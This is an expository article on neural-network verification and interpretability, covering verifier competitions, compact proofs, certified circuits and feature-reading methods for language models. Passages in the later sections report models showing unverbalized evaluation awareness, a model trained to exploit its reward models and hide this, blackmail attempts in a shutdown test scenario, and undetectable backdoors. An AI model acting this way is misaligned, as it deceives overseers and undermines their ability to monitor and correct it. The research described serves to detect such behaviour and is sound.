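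### A network with two neurons

Much of this research concerns networks whose activation function replaces negative totals with zero. Engineers call this function ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Here is a network with two such neurons and one input x, which can be any number from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

Suppose we have to prove that y never exceeds 0.8. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take:

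1. Since x lies between 0 and 1, both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 1.

This doesn't prove the property, because 1 is more than 0.8. But y could reach 1 only if both neurons were at their maximum together, which would require x to be 0 and 1 at once. Interval bounds ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same x.

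We can restore it by splitting the input range at 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5. When x is at least 0.5, the second outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5. So y is at most 0.5, its true maximum, in both cases, and this proves the property.

Methods such as interval bounds are sound but incomplete, meaning that everything they prove is true but they can't prove every true property. Loose bounds are often good enough. If the property had been that y never exceeds 1.2, interval bounds would have proved it at once.

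Splitting works because it settles whether each neuron is on (its total is positive) or off. Once every neuron is settled, the network is a linear function, and a computer can find its maximum quickly. But n undecided neurons have 2ⁿ on-off combinations, and in the worst case a verifier has to check them all. Ten neurons give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. If a neuron's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is never above the straight line that joins its outputs at the two ends:

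ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, the linear bounds limit the first neuron to at most 0.5x and the second to at most 0.5(1 − x). These add up to 0.5 for every x, so the bounds give the true maximum without any splitting. In larger networks, there is usually a gap between the linear bounds and the true maximum, and the best current tools split neurons only until the bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

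### Hard puzzles and aircraft

No known method avoids the explosion of cases for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of search problems with no known efficient general method. It also belongs to NP, because anyone given an input that violates the property can confirm the violation quickly by running the network.

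The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. In a simplified version, with 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition becomes

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The result is 0 if c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up the results for m such conditions can reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, and the two-neuron network above can check this because its output reaches 0.5 only at those two values. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have looked for such a method since the 1970s without success.

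Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified networks that engineers had built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes in five numbers about the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had checked earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still fail somewhere between the tested points.

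Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Their tool proved a harder property for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs averaged about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than 2 × 10⁹⁰. Once the tool had split about 10 per cent of the neurons, the tighter bounds often settled the rest.

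### The networks that verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. These included the cases on which the 2017 tool had run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. Its results varied with the type of network:

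| Networks | Weights | Problems settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest of these, VGG-16, is tiny compared with a leading language model. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The gap between the largest networks in each group is not closing. The competition's VGG-16 problems date from 2022, and VGG-16 is also the largest network tested in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The competition is growing, however, with 13 tools in 2026, while *The 6th International Verification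 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams.

Transformers are harder to verify than other networks of similar size. Their attention operation multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and straight-line bounds fit such products poorly. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and the researchers who supplied them simplified the design to make verification feasible. These models classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

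Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit all the weights and the bounds' coefficients on one graphics chip. They adapted methods for training large models to spread this load over several chips. Researchers have also begun to apply incomplete verifiers to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, does this with a tool called CORA.

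Even for VGG-16, the guarantees cover a very small fraction of the network's possible inputs. Each of the 18 problems is to determine whether small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, can change the network's answer. A proof that they cannot covers an enormous number of nearly identical images, but each new photograph requires a new proof. The equivalent for a language model would be a guarantee about slight variations of one request.

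The verifiers themselves have bugs. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network, but a claim that no violation exists is much harder to check, and the organisers accept it unless another tool finds a valid violation. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner managed only 123. ACT may have been right, but it had ten incorrect results on other problems. The researchers who chose these 200 had also removed the images for which violations were easy to find. Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

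AI may speed up the development of such tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error.

### How hard is a typical network?

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so every known method is slow on some networks, but these may be very unlike the networks people train. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. The competition included 100 of them, for puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled them all, although 100 true-or-false variables allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

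How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but has more undecided neurons, which makes it harder to verify. Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify, but these networks perform somewhat worse. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in any pixel value would make the answer wrong. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, but without this kind of guarantee.

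These results are encouraging for small networks, but no theorem establishes whether faster computers would make a typical language model easy to verify. A network's general architecture provides little information that a verifier can use, so some researchers have tried to shorten proofs by first finding out how a particular network works.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy, which would guarantee a minimum rate of correct answers but not a correct answer for every input.

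There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined the weights. They found that the transformer pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then copies the number it attends to most.

Attention produces a weighted average of what the model reads from each position, so if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Take the input 7, 12, 40, 3. The simpler inputs keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 3, and use at most one other number from the original, as in 7, 7, 40, 3 or 12, 12, 40, 3. If the model answers 40 for all of these, it also answers 40 for the original. The proof then needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, which removes most of the work.

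Still shorter proofs use the whole explanation. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Use part of the structure | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2 |

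The shortest proofs give the loosest bounds. But among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation used in the proof was closer to what the model does. One improvement raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same number of operations. The weaker proof had allowed two parts of the model to have different values for the same number, as interval bounds do in the two-neuron example. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a good explanation should lead to a short, tight proof.

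The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is unstructured error, the small remainder that no explanation accounts for. Suppose each of 100 layers adds an error of +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 10. But unless someone can show why they cancel, the proven bound has to be 100. In a real network, errors can also multiply from one step to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and they suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of proofs.

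### Circuits with a certificate

Verifiers can also check explanations of larger networks, one piece at a time. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. They switch off the other components, usually by fixing their values, and see whether the output stays nearly the same on sample inputs. But a circuit that matches the network on those samples may not match it on slightly different inputs.

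Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one large network with a shared input, so that an ordinary verifier can put a bound on the difference between the two outputs. Their basic search works as follows:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Remove one component and ask the verifier to prove that the outputs still differ by no more than a set amount, for every input in a small region around the chosen images.
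3. If the proof succeeds, leave the component out. If not, put it back.
4. Continue until every component has had its turn.

They compared this with the same search using samples, on small image-recognition networks and with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The sampled circuits took less than a second on average to find:

| Images | Average components in sampled circuits | Average components in certified circuits | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region (per cent) | Average time to find a certified circuit (minutes) |
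|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 17 |
| Runway views for taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 3 |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger. This is strong evidence that matching the network on a few samples is not enough reason to trust a circuit, at least in networks of this kind. The certificate guarantees only that the circuit can stand in for the network near the chosen images, and does not explain what the circuit does.

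A certified circuit may also contain unnecessary parts. For example, if two components cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, so a search that removes components one at a time keeps both, although it could safely remove the pair. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search leaves no such removable group under stricter conditions, which also cover changes to the values of the switched-off components.

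All this depends on verifiers, so for now it works only on small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a similar aim and extends findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it.

### Saying what to prove

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. Mathematics shows how much is possible when the property is clear. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That is far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,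 2026). They could do this because mathematicians can state the hypothesis exactly: whenever the zeta function ζ(s) is zero and the real part of s lies between 0 and 1, that real part is ½. People still have to make sure that a Lean file states this correctly, but the computer can check the rest.

No one has written a comparable statement of "this system causes no harm". Such a statement would have to define harm in terms of a network's inputs and outputs, which is the same problem Melo and colleagues faced in writing their judge function. Even a perfect verifier would need a defined property to check, so this difficulty is separate from Rice's theorem.

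Stating the right property can be difficult even for a network with five inputs and five outputs. Katz and colleagues tested the property that the aircraft networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The property later turned out to be wrong. The behaviour it ruled out was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

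The problem is worse for language. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. To represent the different ways of wording a sentence, the researchers generated rephrasings of it and took the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The classifier had to give the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. But a violation may lie at a point that corresponds to no sentence, and a real user's rephrasing may fall outside the box. A proof about the box is therefore only indirect evidence about how the classifier handles real sentences.

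Some researchers reply that we should verify what a system produces instead of the network itself. Nobody had to verify Claude to trust the Riemann proof, for example. An AI system could also write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and people would run the program only if the proof passes a check. This works however large and opaque the network is, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. But someone still has to write the specification, so the approach suits a sorting program or an encryption library much better than legal advice.

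*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious use of proof that covers a system's actions in the world. It would combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system's actions meet the specification within the model. People may be able to define harm within a model that covers only a limited setting, such as one factory or one power grid.

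The competition includes a miniature version, in which a neural network controls a drone flying in two dimensions. A second small network models the physics of the drone's flight, and the verifier has to prove that the controller keeps the drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with a proof. These proofs only cover the modelled drone, so a real one could still crash in a gust of wind that the model left out. Engineers could include a range of winds in the model, or have the drone switch to a simple backup controller when conditions get too unusual. This seems feasible for drones, but a similar proof for an assistant that talks to millions of people would need a model of how those people respond, and no one knows how to build one accurate enough.

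Another advantage of checking outputs is that it doesn't depend on finding everything hidden in the weights. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, networks can contain behaviour that no efficient inspection finds. A program that checks every output can still block the results of such behaviour, but only if they violate a property someone has specified.

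## Explaining a network's internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network to find out how it produces its behaviour. Unlike formal verification, this does not require anyone to state a property in advance. An accurate account of the mechanism could support predictions about untested situations, as Newton's theory did for newly discovered planets. But the account has to cover the part of the network that matters for the prediction, and researchers need some way to check it.

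### From activations to circuits

Most studies go through four steps:

1. Record the activations, which are the lists of numbers inside the model, while it processes a text.
2. Break down each list into features, patterns that stand for something people recognise, such as rabbits or a rhyme.
3. Trace how the features affect one another and the output. The features and their connections form a circuit.
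4. Intervene to test the account. If the circuit is right, weakening or replacing a feature should change the output in a predictable way.

Researchers introduced the second step because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is active at a time, the pair of values identifies it, even though each neuron responds to more than one concept.

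A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for such combinations. It approximates an activation h as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that belongs to one feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which is never negative. Training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the approximation error. The second pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so that a few features account for each activation, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find. People, or another model, name the features afterwards based on the texts that activate them most.

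### A planned rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a version of this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained 30 million features to imitate the calculations of the model's neurons, which let them work out how much each active feature contributed to later ones.

In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The trace showed that candidate rhymes were active before the model wrote any of the second line, whereas a model that produces one token at a time might have improvised until the last word. Features for the sound of "grab it" were active at the end of the first line, and at the line break they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then influenced the last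 word and some of the words leading up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Someone reading the features at the line break could therefore have predicted the next line's last word seven words in advance.

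The published examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a person needs a few hours to understand a circuit, even for a prompt of tens of words. If the effort grew in proportion to length, at three hours for every 50 words, analysing an agent's run of 100,000 tokens would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

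Even a successful trace leaves out much of the computation. In the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with their best set of learned features. The replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. To trace a particular prompt, they added correction terms that make the replacement's output match the original's but don't explain the difference. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what information passed from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier word.

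### Descriptions in ordinary language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with lists of features. They train two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and describes it in a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

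FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing this average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

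The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and far more capable model. The description at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then had the second copy convert both the original and edited versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

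The method gave a more useful prediction when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

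They also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness by this measure, and on seven of those 10 the model's written text never showed any. Of 50 real coding sessions, only two were counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests. Rewriting the test prompts to sound more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

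These comparisons suggest that the measure follows something real, but it is not a calibrated probability. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned it, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the relevant passage.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model believes this way.

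The method also requires a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every step of a 100,000-token run would take 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens. The method can therefore help with a suspicious passage, but it takes too much computation to predict an agent's every action.

AI agents can do some of the work of reading these descriptions. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit flaws in the models that score its answers, and to hide this. Agents with access to the descriptions could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do reliably. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect a known habit, such as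 adding chocolate to recipes, to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The descriptions also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on, and those from a later layer never mentioned the motive.

### Words the model is disposed to say

A cheaper method needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in the activation at a given layer would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers J for each layer. The "J-lens" then turns an activation h into a ranking of words:

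lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them in this case.

Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, and the answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

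They also tested whether one pattern plays the same role in different tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent, as predicted. Across 192 such swaps, which also included months, animals and number words, 76 gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 with a stronger intervention. Even then, the account correctly predicted only about half of these simple cases, so it offers nothing close to a guarantee, though the failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens.

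Words in the lens can also give false warnings. In a version of the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before the model had written anything. In 180 ordinary runs with six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail, so any alarm triggered by these words would have been false.

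The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words, and the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, though in most it still refused, on ethical grounds. This result estimates how the model behaves when it takes the scenario to be real, which ordinary testing could not reveal. The estimate is rough, since removing the patterns may have affected other reasoning too.

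The patterns the lens finds account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might not depend on them either, so the absence of worrying words in the lens's output is weak evidence of safety.

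### Are the neurons readable after all?

All these methods assume that a network's own neurons are too tangled to read directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped establish that view, rejected it in October 2026 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he offered as a working hypothesis. The essay set off the public debate about whether neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had feared.

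One famous piece of evidence for tangling was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He also argues that neurons in language models usually start with one meaning and then acquire related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

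In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he now estimates that about 90 per cent have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and acknowledges that these estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation he includes.

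A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It used AI agents to run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. To test the descriptions, a second model that saw only a description had to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions hold beyond the examples that produced them.

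As with warnings of rare harms, false alarms are a problem when predicting whether a neuron that seldom fires will do so. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and a predictor is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only about 2 per cent of the passages the predictor flags.

Other research supports parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) shows that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds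 "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

Even when people can understand each neuron, a model is hard to understand because it uses so many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. For each token, the test kept the most active neurons, set the others to zero, and measured how many the model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had accepted. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the descriptions of all the neurons the largest model needs for a single token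 would take 33 days without a break.

A rise of 2.9 per cent is not negligible either. For the model with a loss of 2.05 in the earlier scaling-law example, it would undo the benefit of nearly tripling the training computation.

Several experts doubt the larger claim. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also disputes Cammarata's claim.

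These doubts are compatible with the measurements. Cammarata and his colleagues have good evidence that many neurons are easier to describe than people thought, which removes one obstacle to predicting a model's behaviour. But researchers would also have to work out how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine, and so far they have done this only for small pieces of behaviour.

### Networks trained to be simple

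Another approach is to train a network that has fewer connections to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They searched each model for the smallest part, or circuit, that could do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

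One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the lists are nested. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would underestimate the nesting in long lists, a failure nobody had observed. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, whose mechanisms the researchers had not analysed.

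A sparse model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and leading models have thousands of times as many.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Better tools and cheaper computation may not be enough, because some questions about networks are intractable in the worst case. Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and a decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. For a single decision by each kind of model, they asked how hard it is to answer questions such as these:

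| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to change to reverse the decision? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | Quick | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a "yes"? | At least NP-hard | Quick | At least NP-hard |

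Neural networks are the hardest to explain on the first two questions and no easier than linear models on the third, although the last two entries in the neural-network column rest on standard conjectures or classes beyond NP. The two simple kinds of model each have a question that is hard for them, so which one is easier to interpret depends on what people want to know.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) did the same for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One of their queries is whether a given network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for a given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but trying every subset of neurons to find one is impractical, because even 60 neurons have about 10¹⁸ subsets. The query is NP-hard, and finding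 a circuit that works on every input is harder still. For many such queries, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation, assuming standard conjectures.

Less demanding queries are tractable. For example, we can find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain useless ones. We put the neurons in any order and look for a point where removing one more changes the output. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so we can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range between them, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. It is also quick to check which neurons fire on one given set of inputs and not on another, which is close to what Goodfire's agents do.

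In practice, researchers remove the components that seem least important, or rank components by estimated influence. The theorems imply that no fast method of this kind can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest for every network. Two teams may therefore find different working circuits for the same behaviour, and a large circuit doesn't prove that the behaviour is complicated. As with verification, trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Heuristics can still find useful circuits, but researchers need separate evidence that a circuit works on new inputs. The certified circuits described earlier provide this evidence for small networks.

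### Whether people could follow the explanation

People might be unable to understand even a complete and accurate account of a network. According to another Newsroom America summary, the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to find solutions in physics that physicists can't follow, and calls this the "dystopia of future science". He hopes other tools, perhaps also based on AI, can break such solutions into manageable pieces.

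Chess offers a partial test. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, so it had no reason to use human concepts. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for concepts in it that people could learn:

1. Compare AlphaZero's activations for the moves it prefers with those for worse alternatives, and find patterns that distinguish them.
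2. Keep the patterns that are unlike anything found in human games.
3. Show example positions for each pattern to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and keep the pattern only if this improves its play on new positions.
4. Have grandmasters solve positions that involve the concept, show them AlphaZero's moves, and then test them on new positions.

All four grandmasters did better after the lesson. Some of the improvement could be due to practice, or to chance, since there were so few players. Their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas, but it is hard to tell how completely. The third step selected concepts that another player could learn from a few examples, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

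The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and they learned from positions and moves without verbal explanation. Safety researchers have no comparable expertise in the internal patterns of a language model. But they could still take the final step, by predicting a model's answers to new prompts before and after studying an explanation of its circuit. If their predictions didn't improve, the explanation would be of little use for oversight, however accurate.

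### Reliable detector or extra safeguard

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, sets the ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The chocolate recipe experiment supports this hope, since agents found the model's hidden motive. But the model had one planted flaw, and the agents knew there was something to find. Relying on a detector also requires knowing how often it misses problems, which is hard to measure for a production model because nobody has a full list of its problems.

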